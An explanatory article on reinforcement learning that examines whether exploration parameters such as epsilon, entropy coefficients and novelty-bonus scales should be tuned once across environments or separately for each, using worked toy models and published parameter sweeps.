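# Hyperparameter sensitivity in reinforcement learning: setting exploration parameters for each environment

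## Exploration parameters and what it means to tune them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers call the program the agent and the task it acts in the environment, which might be a single Atari game, a simulated robot or a set of maths problems. The agent isn't given the right answers, so it has to explore by trying different actions. How much it explores depends on a few numbers, called exploration parameters, that a person sets before training starts. They are hyperparameters, which are settings that the experimenter fixes and the agent's main learning rule doesn't change.

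Tuning a hyperparameter means trying several values and keeping the one that scores best. The best value in one environment is often a poor one in another, so anyone who compares algorithms across many environments has to decide whether to tune once for all of them or separately for each.

### One agent in one maze

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple maze as an example. At each step, an agent picks a direction and moves. The square it stands on is the state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing that policy. Every step gives a reward of 0 except the one that reaches the goal, which gives 1 and ends the episode.

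The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards counting for less. In this maze, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the discount factor. Since only the last step gives a reward, an episode of $T$ steps has a return of $0.99^{T-1}$. The return is about 0.86 for an episode of 16 steps and about 0.14 for one of 200 steps, so the agent gets a higher return by finding a shorter path.

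A training curve plots return against the amount of training. This agent's curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent first reached the goal by chance in under 200 steps. The curve then stays flat near zero for a while because the second episode took so long that its return was almost zero. After that the agent improves, and by the end it reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. The curve's average height is 0.827.

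A good result from a single run might be luck. When Patterson and colleagues ran 30 agents with the same algorithm in the same maze, the best and the worst differed a great deal. Agents can differ from the start, because the initial weights of a neural network are usually random, and a chance event early in training changes what an agent sees afterwards. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and repeated runs use different seeds. Patterson and colleagues judge that five runs are almost always too few to support a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are badly skewed. The need to repeat runs for each setting is a large part of why tuning takes so much computation.

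### Why an agent has to explore

Suppose the maze agent's first success took 60 steps. If it repeated that route forever, it would collect a return of about 0.55 each time and never learn that a 16-step route exists, because it only learns about squares it visits. But a detour in search of a shorter route may lead nowhere, and the episode then earns a lower return than the known route would have. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this exploration–exploitation trade-off as a crucial open problem. They list several things that affect it, including how the environment responds to actions, how many states and actions there are, and how many training steps the agent gets.

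How much an exploratory detour lowers an agent's score also depends on how the experimenter calculates that score. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, separate two cases. If the only goal is to end up with a good policy, the agent could explore all the time, as long as that led it to the best policy sooner. The usual score is then the return of the best policy found. If the agent is learning while deployed, for example in a factory, the reward it misses while exploring is a real loss, and the usual score is the average return over training or the area under the training curve. The best value of an exploration parameter can therefore differ between the two cases, even in the same environment.

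### The main controls

The oldest control still in wide use is epsilon-greedy choice. At each step the agent rates its actions and then picks as follows:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{the best-rated action} & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With epsilon at 0 the agent never explores on purpose, and with epsilon at 1 it acts entirely at random. Between these extremes, a small change in epsilon can have a large effect. If an agent has four possible moves and a random action can be any of them, it completes a known 15-step route without a wrong move only about 31% of the time at epsilon = 0.1, compared with about 89% at epsilon = 0.01. Amin and colleagues note that people usually set epsilon by hand to suit the problem.

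Epsilon-greedy choice suits agents that rate actions. Many others learn the probabilities of the policy directly, and for these the common control is an entropy term. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

For four equally likely moves it is about 1.39, and for a policy that always makes the same move it is 0. The experimenter adds it to what the agent is trying to maximise:

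$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient, also called the temperature in work on maximum-entropy methods. The larger it is, the more expected return the agent will give up to stay random. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) added such a term to their A3C agent and found that it improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on one fixed, mediocre way of acting. They write the coefficient as $\beta$, which other papers use for other quantities.

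That something else is the weight on an exploration bonus. Random moves are a poor way to find a reward that lies hundreds of steps away, so some agents get paid for novelty itself. The agent trains on

$$r' = r + \beta\, b$$

where $r$ is the environment's own reward, $b$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is the bonus coefficient. The simplest bonus counts visits. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, used $b = 1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$. (They grouped similar states together first, since in a video game almost no screen ever comes up twice.) They trained the agent on reward plus bonus but scored it on reward alone, and that is the sensible way to do it, because otherwise a larger $\beta$ would raise the score by itself.

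In the maze, setting $\beta = 0.1$ gives the agent a bonus of 0.1 for entering a new square, a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. By the hundredth visit to that square, the bonus has fallen to 0.01. With $\beta = 10$, the bonus for a new square is ten times the goal reward, so the agent has good reason to ignore the goal until repeated visits have shrunk the bonuses everywhere else.

Where counting is hard, the bonus can be a prediction error, on the idea that an agent predicts badly what it has rarely seen. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation, in which one neural network learns to copy the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the copying error on the current observation. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues,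 2017), the bonus is the agent's error in predicting the consequences of its own actions. These errors have no natural unit, and Burda and colleagues warn that their size can vary greatly between environments and over the course of training, which makes it hard to find hyperparameters that work everywhere. They keep the bonus on a steady scale by dividing it by a running estimate of its spread. This does not change the scale of the environment's own reward, which may be 1 in one game and 1,000 in another.

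An agent can have more than one of these controls at once. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a simulator for battles between teams of agents, reports a grid search over an entropy coefficient and the coefficient on a random-network-distillation bonus. In two scenarios where reward was rare, return rose with the bonus coefficient and fell with the entropy coefficient. Whether more exploration helped in these scenarios therefore depended on the kind of exploration, and a single exploration parameter would have hidden that difference.

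The same terms apply to training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the model itself as the policy. An episode is one complete response, and the reward typically comes only at the end, for example for a correct answer. The paper lists entropy terms and novelty bonuses among the exploration methods for these models.

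### Three ways to set a value, and what each costs

To set an exploration parameter, an experimenter can use the default value from an earlier paper or software library, search for one value that does well on average across a suite of environments, or search for the best value in each environment separately.

Testing five candidate values of epsilon with ten seeds each in a suite of 20 environments takes 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 training runs. A final test with ten fresh seeds per environment takes another 10 × 20 = 200 runs, whether the experimenter chose one value for the whole suite or one for each environment.

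| Way of setting epsilon | Tuning runs | Final test runs | Extra tuning runs for a 21st environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit a default | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| One value for the suite | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| One value for each environment | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

The last two rows require the same number of runs because they use the same runs and differ only in how the results are read. Choosing one value for the suite means averaging 200 runs for each candidate, while choosing a value for one environment relies on only ten, so a lucky seed can easily put the wrong value on top. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) argues that suite-wide tuning can therefore work with far fewer seeds. With three seeds, the search above shrinks to 300 runs. Tuning each environment separately does not allow this reduction, and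 *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends at least five seeds for tuning, with separate ones for the final test.

Some published studies have used about this many tuning runs or more. To compare two kinds of random noise for exploration on 28 simulated control tasks, Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings with three runs in each task, for a total of 3,024 runs. They then used 840 more to test the setting they had chosen. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) reports a separate search for each combination of five algorithms and three groups of tasks. With 75 trials per search and four seeds per trial, tuning took 4,500 runs before the final experiments began, though these runs were much shorter than the final ones.

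Some compromises require less computation. Mnih and colleagues tuned the learning rate and one other optimisation setting on six Atari games, then froze all hyperparameters for the full set of 57. These included the entropy coefficient, so all 57 games used the same value despite being very different. A default can also work well if it is based on earlier tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) derives recommended defaults from a very broad sweep.

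Papers mix these practices. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses a single setting in one set of experiments, chosen by grid search over 20 environments and rerun with 100 seeds. In another set, it tunes two parameters separately for each environment because the earlier work it compares against did so. Matching the baseline this way is reasonable, but it means that two scores in the same paper can reflect quite different amounts of environment-specific tuning.

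This arithmetic assumes a simulator, where a failed run wastes only computing time. Vandergrift and colleagues list parallel tuning, such as grid search, as a technique for solving simulators but not for agents that learn in deployment. When a learning agent controls a data centre's cooling, for example, the operator doesn't have 50 copies of the data centre on which to test five values of epsilon.

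### How many settings there are

Epsilon is rarely the only hyperparameter to set. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted the hyperparameters of well-known algorithms, leaving out those that describe the shape of the neural network. Q-learning, from 1989, has three: a step size, epsilon and the discount factor. DQN, which brought deep neural networks to Atari games in 2013, has 16. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines several improvements to DQN, has 25, and Agent57, from 2020, has 34. The number has also grown in other families of algorithms. PPO, a widely used method that learns its policy directly, has 24, and DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its environment, has 41.

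Testing five values for each of Q-learning's three hyperparameters means 125 combinations, and doing the same for DQN's 16 means about 153 billion, not counting different seeds or environments. Nobody searches all of those, and according to Adkins and colleagues, many published results rely on a mixture of defaults and informal hand-tuning of a few hyperparameters, such as the learning rate.

It is hard to know in advance which few hyperparameters to tune. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on 54 Atari games, but across 57 continuous-control environments the most important hyperparameter often changed from one environment to the next. Exploration parameters share the tuning budget with all the others, and a researcher who leaves one at its default is still choosing a value for it, the same one in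 every environment.

An exploration parameter can have one value for a whole set of environments or be tuned separately for each. To help measure whether one value is good enough, Adkins and colleagues define hyperparameter sensitivity as the score with separate tuning minus the score of the best single setting. If the difference is small, separate tuning mostly wastes computation. If it is large, a comparison of algorithms at one shared value may reflect which algorithm that value happened to suit more than which algorithm is better. Agents that adjust their own exploration might make the choice between shared and separate values unnecessary, though the adjustment rule has settings too.

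## Why the best amount of exploration depends on the environment

The best value of an exploration parameter can change with the units used for an environment's rewards. It also depends on how many unusual moves the agent must make in a row, how much reward a single mistake loses, and how noisy the rewards are. Small mathematical models help to separate these causes because they are simple enough to calculate or approximate the best value.

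### The unit of reward

Suppose that a new version of a game pays $k$ times as much for everything. Every policy then has $k$ times its old expected return, but its entropy is the same as before. An agent with entropy coefficient $\alpha$ now maximises

$$k\,\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[H] = k\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,\mathbb{E}[H]\right)$$

The factor $k$ outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best. The expression inside the brackets is the old objective with a coefficient of $\alpha/k$, so the experimenter has to raise the coefficient to $k\alpha$ to recover the old optimum.

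The same argument works for exploration bonuses. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, split the agent's expected return into $Q + \beta U$, where $Q$ is the expected discounted sum of the environment's rewards and $U$ is the expected discounted sum of the bonuses. (They write $\kappa$ for $\beta$.) Multiplying the rewards by $k$ changes this to $kQ + \beta U$. If the bonus depends on visits or prediction errors and not on reward, $U$ stays the same, so $\beta$ must also be multiplied by $k$ to keep the same balance.

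A one-step choice shows how much this can matter. Let one action pay 1 and the other 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the better action. The agent maximises $p + \alpha H(p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\alpha}}$$

With a coefficient of $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent takes the better of two actions 99.995% of the time if that action's reward is 1, but only 52.5% of the time if its reward is 0.01.

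Epsilon doesn't need rescaling, because multiplying all the ratings by $k$ doesn't change which action is rated highest. Rescaling $\alpha$ and $\beta$ restores the optimum, but training may still proceed differently because larger rewards can also make the agent's updates larger.

Reward normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which removes the factor $k$ once the estimate has settled. Settling can take a long time when rewards are rare, because the agent has nothing to estimate the spread from until it finds its first reward. As the estimate changes, the effective strength of the entropy term or bonus changes too.

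Normalisation also doesn't equalise the gap between the best and second-best options. Suppose one environment offers two routes with returns of 1 and 0, and another offers three with returns of 1, 0.9 and 0. The range is the same, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ the agent picks the best route 99.995% of the time in the first environment and 73% of the time in the second, though most of its mistakes in the second reduce the return by only 0.1. Picking the best route 99% of the time requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.22 with two routes and 0.022 with three.

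Episode length also matters if the agent receives an entropy bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, at every step. Ignoring discounting, an agent that chooses evenly among four moves collects a total bonus of $139\alpha$ over 100 steps and $13.9\alpha$ over ten. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the total is 1.39 in the long episode, which exceeds a goal reward of 1, but only 0.139 in the short one.

### Long detours and narrow paths

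Two environments can need opposite exploration settings even if their rewards are identical. Suppose each state offers two actions and the agent is epsilon-greedy. A random action is equally likely to be either one, so the agent takes the action it rates lower with probability $\varepsilon/2$.

In the detour environment, the agent's ratings are wrong. The goal lies at the end of $N$ steps, and at each one the agent must take the action it rates lower, or else start again. An attempt succeeds with probability

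$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^N$$

In the narrow-path environment, the ratings are right, but a single wrong move ends the attempt. The agent gets through $N$ steps with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^N$$

An epsilon-greedy agent with two actions takes the non-greedy one with probability epsilon/2 at each step. If reaching the goal requires a detour of five non-greedy actions in a row, the agent succeeds with probability $0.05^5$, or about once in 3.2 million attempts, at epsilon = 0.1, and with probability $0.5^5$, or once in 32, at epsilon = 1. If the goal lies at the end of a path that requires 100 greedy actions in a row, the probability of success is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, at epsilon = 0.1, and $0.995^{100}$, or 61%, at epsilon = 0.01.

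| Epsilon | Chance of completing a 5-step detour | Chance of completing a 100-step path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32 | about 1 in $10^{30}$ |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3.2 million | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 320 billion | 61% |

No value in the table is any good for both. A game can also contain both problems, for example if the agent already knows the first $M$ moves and then has to try $N$ new ones. Writing $x$ for $\varepsilon/2$, the chance of success is $(1-x)^M x^N$. Its logarithm is $M\ln(1-x) + N\ln x$, which is highest where $N/x = M/(1-x)$, so the best setting is

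$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{2N}{M+N}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With 100 known moves and five new ones, the best epsilon is about 0.095. With ten known moves and five new ones it is about 0.67. Finding the best value may still not help much. In the game with 100 known moves, an epsilon of 0.095 leads to success only about once in 540 million attempts, so the experimenter needs a better way of exploring more than a better epsilon.

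Many experimenters start with a high epsilon and lower it during training, which gives the agent time to find a detour before it has to act precisely. They have to choose how fast to lower it. At epsilon = 1, the agent needs 95 attempts for a 95% chance of completing a five-step detour at least once, and about 3,070 for a ten-step one. A schedule that suits the shorter detour lowers epsilon far too early for the longer one.

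These calculations assume that the agent's ratings stay the same from one attempt to the next. They also overstate the harm on the narrow path if the experimenter switches exploration off for the final test. In that case, random moves affect the test result only if they stop the agent from learning the far end of the path during training.

### How long to compare two options

Exploration also loses reward in environments where no single mistake is serious. The standard model for this is the bandit problem, which has one state and several actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. With two arms, the difference between the averages is the gap, $\Delta$. The agent plays $n$ rounds, and its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with always choosing the better arm.

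The textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) covers a strategy called explore-then-commit, in which the agent tries each arm $m$ times and then stays with the one that has the higher average. Trying the worse arm $m$ times costs $m\Delta$. The agent may then commit to the wrong arm, with a probability of at most $e^{-m\Delta^2/4}$, and lose $\Delta$ in each remaining round. Since there are fewer than $n$ of those,

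$$\text{regret} \le m\Delta + n\Delta\, e^{-m\Delta^2/4}$$

More trials increase the first term and shrink the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $e^{m\Delta^2/4} = n\Delta^2/4$, and so

$$m = \frac{4}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{n\Delta^2}{4}$$

rounded up, with a minimum of one trial. Students at the University of Mannheim derive the same result as an exercise. Over 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.5 gives about 103 trials of each arm, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 1,288.

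The formula assumes independent rewards from distributions that don't change, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter must also know $n$ and $\Delta$. Because the formula minimises an upper limit on regret instead of regret itself, it gives too many trials. For normally distributed rewards, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, derive a sharper formula, which gives about 71 trials for the larger gap and 677 for the smaller one, still almost ten times as many.

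Using the wrong number is expensive in both directions. For normally distributed rewards over 10,000 rounds, the regret works out as follows:

| Trials of each arm | Regret with a gap of 0.5 | Regret with a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 43 | 279 |
| 200 | 100 | 172 |
| 677 | 339 | 96 |

The best single value for the two problems is about 200 trials, which gives an average regret of 136, compared with 69 when each problem has its own value. This difference of 67 is a small example of hyperparameter sensitivity, measured in raw reward rather than normalised scores.

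The best number of trials depends on the ratio of the reward gap to the noise. Dividing all rewards by 10 shrinks both by the same factor, so reward normalisation can't remove this difference.

Garivier and colleagues, however, point out that if the gap is unknown, there is no reasonable way to fix the number of trials in advance, but the agent can use its own data to decide when to stop. Their agent alternates between the arms until the difference between the two averages passes a threshold that falls as trials accumulate. Over a long run, its regret is about $4\ln(n)/\Delta$, the same leading term as for the best fixed number of trials chosen with the gap known. Strategies that keep mixing exploration with exploitation, never committing to one arm, reduce this to $2\ln(n)/\Delta$. In this very simple environment, then, an agent that adapts to its data doesn't need a separately tuned amount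 of exploration, provided it knows how noisy the rewards are.

### The chance of reaching a distant goal

A bandit agent can try any arm at any step, but most agents have to move through other states before they can try something new. In *Success Probability of Exploration*, Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016) wanted to choose exploration parameters for such agents by calculation instead of trial and error. They define the success probability as the chance that an agent with a given parameter finds a good enough policy in a given environment within a given number of steps.

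The best amount of exploration can be calculated for a chain of $n$ states with a goal at the end. In state $i$, the forward action moves the agent one state ahead with probability $p_i$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. The agent tries every action at least $m$ times in each state it has reached, then follows the best policy it can compute from what it has seen. The exploration parameter is therefore $m$, rather than the epsilon of an epsilon-greedy agent.

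If all $m$ forward attempts in a state fail, the agent never learns that there is a next state, and it gives up on going further. This happens with probability $(1-p_i)^m$. To reach the goal, the agent has to get past all $n-1$ links, so its chance is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^m\right]$$

With $m = 10$ and every $p_i$ equal to 0.3, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.77 in a chain of 10 states and 0.18 in a chain of 60. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent 1,000 times for each setting, and the results matched the formula closely. To succeed, the agent must also estimate the goal's value well enough to prefer it to smaller rewards nearby.

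The best setting depends more on how reliable the actions are than on the distance to the goal. For a 95% chance of reaching the goal, solving the formula for $m$ gives $m = 15$ in the ten-state chain and only $m = 20$ in the 60-state chain. If the forward action works 10% of the time instead of 30%, the agent needs $m = 50$ even in the ten-state chain.

Setting $m$ too high wastes steps, and the number wasted also depends on the environment. If a backward move takes the agent back one state, the agent makes about $m/p$ forward attempts from the first state. If a backward move returns it to the start, it makes about $(n-1)m/p$, which is nine times as many in a chain of ten states. The chance of reaching the goal is the same in both chains, but unnecessary exploration wastes far more steps in the second.

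Older theory doesn't resolve this, because it sets $m$ high enough to guarantee good performance in the hardest environment of a given size. Zhang and colleagues note that this setting is likely to make an agent over-explore in ordinary environments, and that in practice people use an $m$ of about 10 to 20 regardless of task size.

Zhang and colleagues' method works only for environments that have a finite number of states and that an experimenter can reduce to a chain. They offer no general procedure for this reduction, but they did it by hand for a maze with traps, and the predictions were still fairly accurate. The formula also needs the probabilities $p_i$, which an agent in a new environment usually has to discover. The method doesn't cover epsilon-greedy agents, but the paper cites earlier proofs, consistent with the detour calculation, that the number of steps epsilon-greedy Q-learning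 needs to reach the goal grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

### When the best amount is zero

Many simulated robots choose continuous quantities, such as velocities, and explore by adding random noise to them. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) derive the best amount of noise for an agent that picks a series of velocities to end up at a target. Most of the reward depends on where the agent stops, and it falls quickly once the agent is farther from the target than the target's width, $w$. The agent learns the average endpoint, and the experimenter sets the variance $v$ of the noise around it.

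In one dimension, let $d$ be the distance from the average endpoint to the target. Averaged over the noise, the reward for reaching the target is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s}\, e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}, \qquad s^2 = w^2 + v$$

The noise makes the target wider in effect, but also makes the average reward at its centre lower. To find the best balance, take the logarithm, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s^2 - d^2/(2s^2)$, and set its derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero. The solution is $s^2 = d^2$, which means

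$$v^* = \begin{cases} d^2 - w^2 & \text{if } d > w \\ 0 & \text{if } d \le w \end{cases}$$

When the agent's average endpoint is 5 away from a target of width 1, the best noise variance is 24, a standard deviation of about 4.9. This makes the expected reward roughly 33,000 times what it would be without noise. Once the average endpoint is within 1 of the target, any noise lowers the expected reward, so the best variance is zero. If the experimenter keeps the variance at 24 when the distance has fallen to 0.5, the expected reward is 20% of the maximum, compared with 88% without noise. The best variance therefore depends on the target's width and its distance from the average endpoint, which changes as the agent learns.

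In the model, training time with fixed noise grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance once that distance is large. It grows only with the cube of the distance if the noise is always set to its best level, but even then it grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions.

In Vastola and Rajan's task, the number of time steps in an episode adds no exponential slowdown. Only the sum of the movements determines where the agent ends up, so a later step can offset a bad one. The detour calculation gives a different result because a single wrong action there sends the agent back to the start.

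The formula for $v^*$ can't be used directly to set noise in practice, because it contains the distance to the target, which the agent is still trying to learn. The "best" noise here is the level that maximises expected reward at each moment, ignoring the cost of effort. The value of zero comes from a model that follows the average update over an unlimited number of episodes with a tiny learning rate. A real agent using the same learning method, REINFORCE, compares the results of randomly varied actions, so with exactly no noise it would have nothing to compare.

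Vastola and Rajan also assume a linear policy with separate parameters for every time step, and actions that don't affect the target. They don't claim that the model explains every environment. In a version where the target's position varies a lot between episodes, they found that the learned weights can temporarily move away from their best values, with the same effect as more exploration. How much noise the experimenter should add may therefore depend on how much the environment already varies.

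### From small models to deep networks

None of these calculations includes a deep network, so they can't show how large the effect is in the agents most researchers now train. A deep network applies what it learns in one state to others that look similar, so one lucky success can improve its choices in states it has never visited, and one misleading reward can make them worse. Its learning rate and other hyperparameters also change how exploration affects its learning.

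Even when the best value changes, keeping the old one may hurt performance only slightly. In the bandit problem with a gap of 0.1, using 600 trials instead of 677 raises regret only from about 96 to 97. The models provide good reasons to expect the best value to differ between environments, but measuring how much score a deep agent loses at the wrong value requires training agents at several values in each environment.

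## Experiments that vary one exploration parameter across environments

In a parameter sweep, the experimenter trains the same agent at several values of one parameter and keeps the other hyperparameters fixed. Many papers report the best value for each environment but not how much worse the agent performed at the other values, so different best values are weaker evidence than they seem that the parameter should be set separately for each environment.

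### Exploration bonuses in small environments

One of the clearest recent sweeps comes from Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, VBE, learns a rating $q(s,a)$ for each action in the usual way, but picks the action with the highest value of

$$q(s,a) + c\,b(s,a)$$

where $b$ is a bonus for uncertainty and $c$ is the bonus scale. The bonus affects only the choice of action and never enters the reward, so an action can have a high bonus before the agent has tried it.

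To calculate the bonus, the agent starts with $k$ random functions $f_i$ that never change, and trains $k$ networks $\hat f_i$ to match them. The bonus is the largest error:

$$b(s,a) = \max_i \left|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\right|$$

Each network $i$ learns from an invented reward of $f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a')$ for a step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum of these rewards, every term after the first cancels, so the correct value for the network to predict is $f_i(s,a)$. Since each network learns from its own estimate of the next step's value, errors in distant states also affect the bonus for actions that lead towards them.

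Wahab and colleagues tried bonus scales of 1, 3 and 10 with ensembles of 1, 2, 8 and 20 networks. In three of their environments, each run lasted 50,000 steps and each result averaged 30 runs:

- In River Swim, the agent can collect a reward of 0.005 downstream or struggle upstream for a reward of 1.
- In Puddle World, it crosses a square to a goal and pays a penalty for entering puddles.
- In Mountain Car, it has to rock an underpowered car out of a valley, and only the goal gives a reward.

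As the bonus scale and ensemble size increased, performance improved in River Swim but got worse in Puddle World and Mountain Car. Wahab and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they replaced the neural networks with linear functions, so a quirk of one network probably doesn't explain it. They plot the losses but don't tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Their explanation is that River Swim needs aggressive exploration and the other two don't. The details of the environments make this plausible. In Puddle World, each move covers 0.005 of the square's width plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the environment already moves the agent around at random. In Mountain Car, the score is the discounted return, so an agent that keeps exploring after it has found the goal lowers its score with every extra step.

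In a fourth environment, Deepsea, the agent crosses a grid and reaches the reward only if it moves right at every step. For their sensitivity test, the researchers kept the bonus scale at 1 and changed only the ensemble size, with five runs instead of 30. Only the ensemble of 20 worked on every grid size.

In a version of Deepsea with no rewards, however, a single network was enough for the agent to visit every state. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the reward-free agents used a simpler function to represent values. But rewards do affect how large the bonus needs to be. If $q$ is the same for every action, the agent picks the action with the largest $b$ whatever the value of $c$. Once rewards make some actions look better than others, the bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the difference.

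### Why the best values can contradict the trend

Wahab and colleagues also list the best combination of scale and ensemble size for VBE and four other methods. Of the other four, DQN-P adds a fixed random function to DQN's action ratings, BDQN keeps an ensemble of ratings and follows one member at a time, and ACB and random network distillation (RND) learn from reward bonuses. The table gives the bonus scale from each best combination.

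| Method | River Swim | Puddle World | Mountain Car | Deepsea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBE | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| DQN-P | 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| BDQN | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ACB | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RND | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

VBE's best scale was smallest in River Swim and largest in Puddle World, which looks like the reverse of the trend. Ensemble size helps explain this, because VBE's best combination used 20 networks in River Swim and one in Puddle World. A larger ensemble also strengthens the bonus, since the largest of 20 errors is usually bigger than a single error.

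Under Wahab and colleagues' assumptions about random initial weights, each error starts out normally distributed around zero. A single error averages 0.80 standard deviations in size, and the largest of 20 averages about 2.17. Multiplying by the bonus scale gives a starting bonus of about 2.2 for the River Swim setting and 8.0 for the Puddle World setting. VBE trains only one randomly chosen network per step, so over 50,000 steps a lone network gets 50,000 updates, while each member of an ensemble of 20 gets about 2,500. The best setting in Puddle World therefore starts with a strong bonus that can fade quickly, and the one in River Swim starts with a weaker bonus that lasts longer, a difference that a sweep of $c$ alone would not have revealed.

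Some entries in the table mean very little. ACB and RND didn't learn to solve Mountain Car, so their "best" scale there is only the least bad one tested. DQN-P and ACB failed in Deepsea, and RND failed to find the best policy there in most runs. All but one of the 20 entries are also at an end of the range from 1 to 10, so a wider sweep might have found better values.

The best bonus scale for an environment also depends on the learning algorithm, so a scale tuned for one agent may not suit another. The ACB and RND agents in the table use a version of DQN. When Wahab and colleagues tested versions that use PPO, the best scale for RND changed from 10 to 1 in River Swim and from 1 to 10 in both Puddle World and Mountain Car. RND still did badly in Mountain Car, so the change there is only weak evidence.

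Wahab and colleagues used a bonus scale of 10 in their main experiments on six Atari games. They also tried a scale of 1 in a variant of VBE with separate networks for each member of the ensemble, training each agent three times for 15 million steps. At a scale of 1, the variant did exceptionally well in Gravitar, but in Pitfall it started well and got worse after 10 million steps. Both games are hard to explore, so a label such as "hard exploration" may not be enough to choose a bonus scale. This evidence is tentative because each agent had only three runs, and Wahab and colleagues call for more investigation of the bonus scale in these games.

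### Entropy in simulated robots

Entropy coefficients raise a similar question, and the unit of reward is an obvious possible explanation. In *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over a series of small steps. A standard policy for continuous control draws actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak, but a diffusion model can spread its choices over several separate groups of good actions.

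They tried entropy coefficients of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in six tasks, kept each value fixed during training, and chose the best for each task:

| Task | Chosen entropy coefficient |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 |
| Ant | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 0.05 |
| Humanoid | 0.02 |
| Swimmer | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 |

The largest value is 20 times the smallest. Three of the six values are at an end of the tested range, so the true best value for HalfCheetah could be above 0.2, and those for Swimmer and Walker2d could be below 0.01. As with VBE, the losses at other values appear only as training curves.

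Dong and colleagues explain that tasks differ in both difficulty and reward scale. The table can't separate these causes, because larger rewards alone require a larger coefficient. Repeating the sweep with the rewards of all six tasks on the same scale could separate them.

How the agent chooses actions after training also affects what the sweep measures. By default, the trained policy proposes ten actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. This removes some of the randomness that a high coefficient leaves in the policy, so any remaining drop in performance is more likely to come from worse learning than from random actions during the test.

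In *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue (2022) ran PPO on simulated control tasks with entropy coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 1 and 10, using ten seeds. PPO learns from advantages, which estimate how much better an action was than the policy's average. Rahman and Xue normalised the advantages, so multiplying every reward by ten would have had little effect on the balance between reward and entropy.

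Even so, the effect of the coefficient depended on the task. A coefficient of 0.01 improved performance over 0 in some environments, while an unsuitable value made it worse in others. At 0.05 and above, entropy grew without limit and most agents failed to reach a reasonable return. Differences in reward units are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the best coefficient varies.

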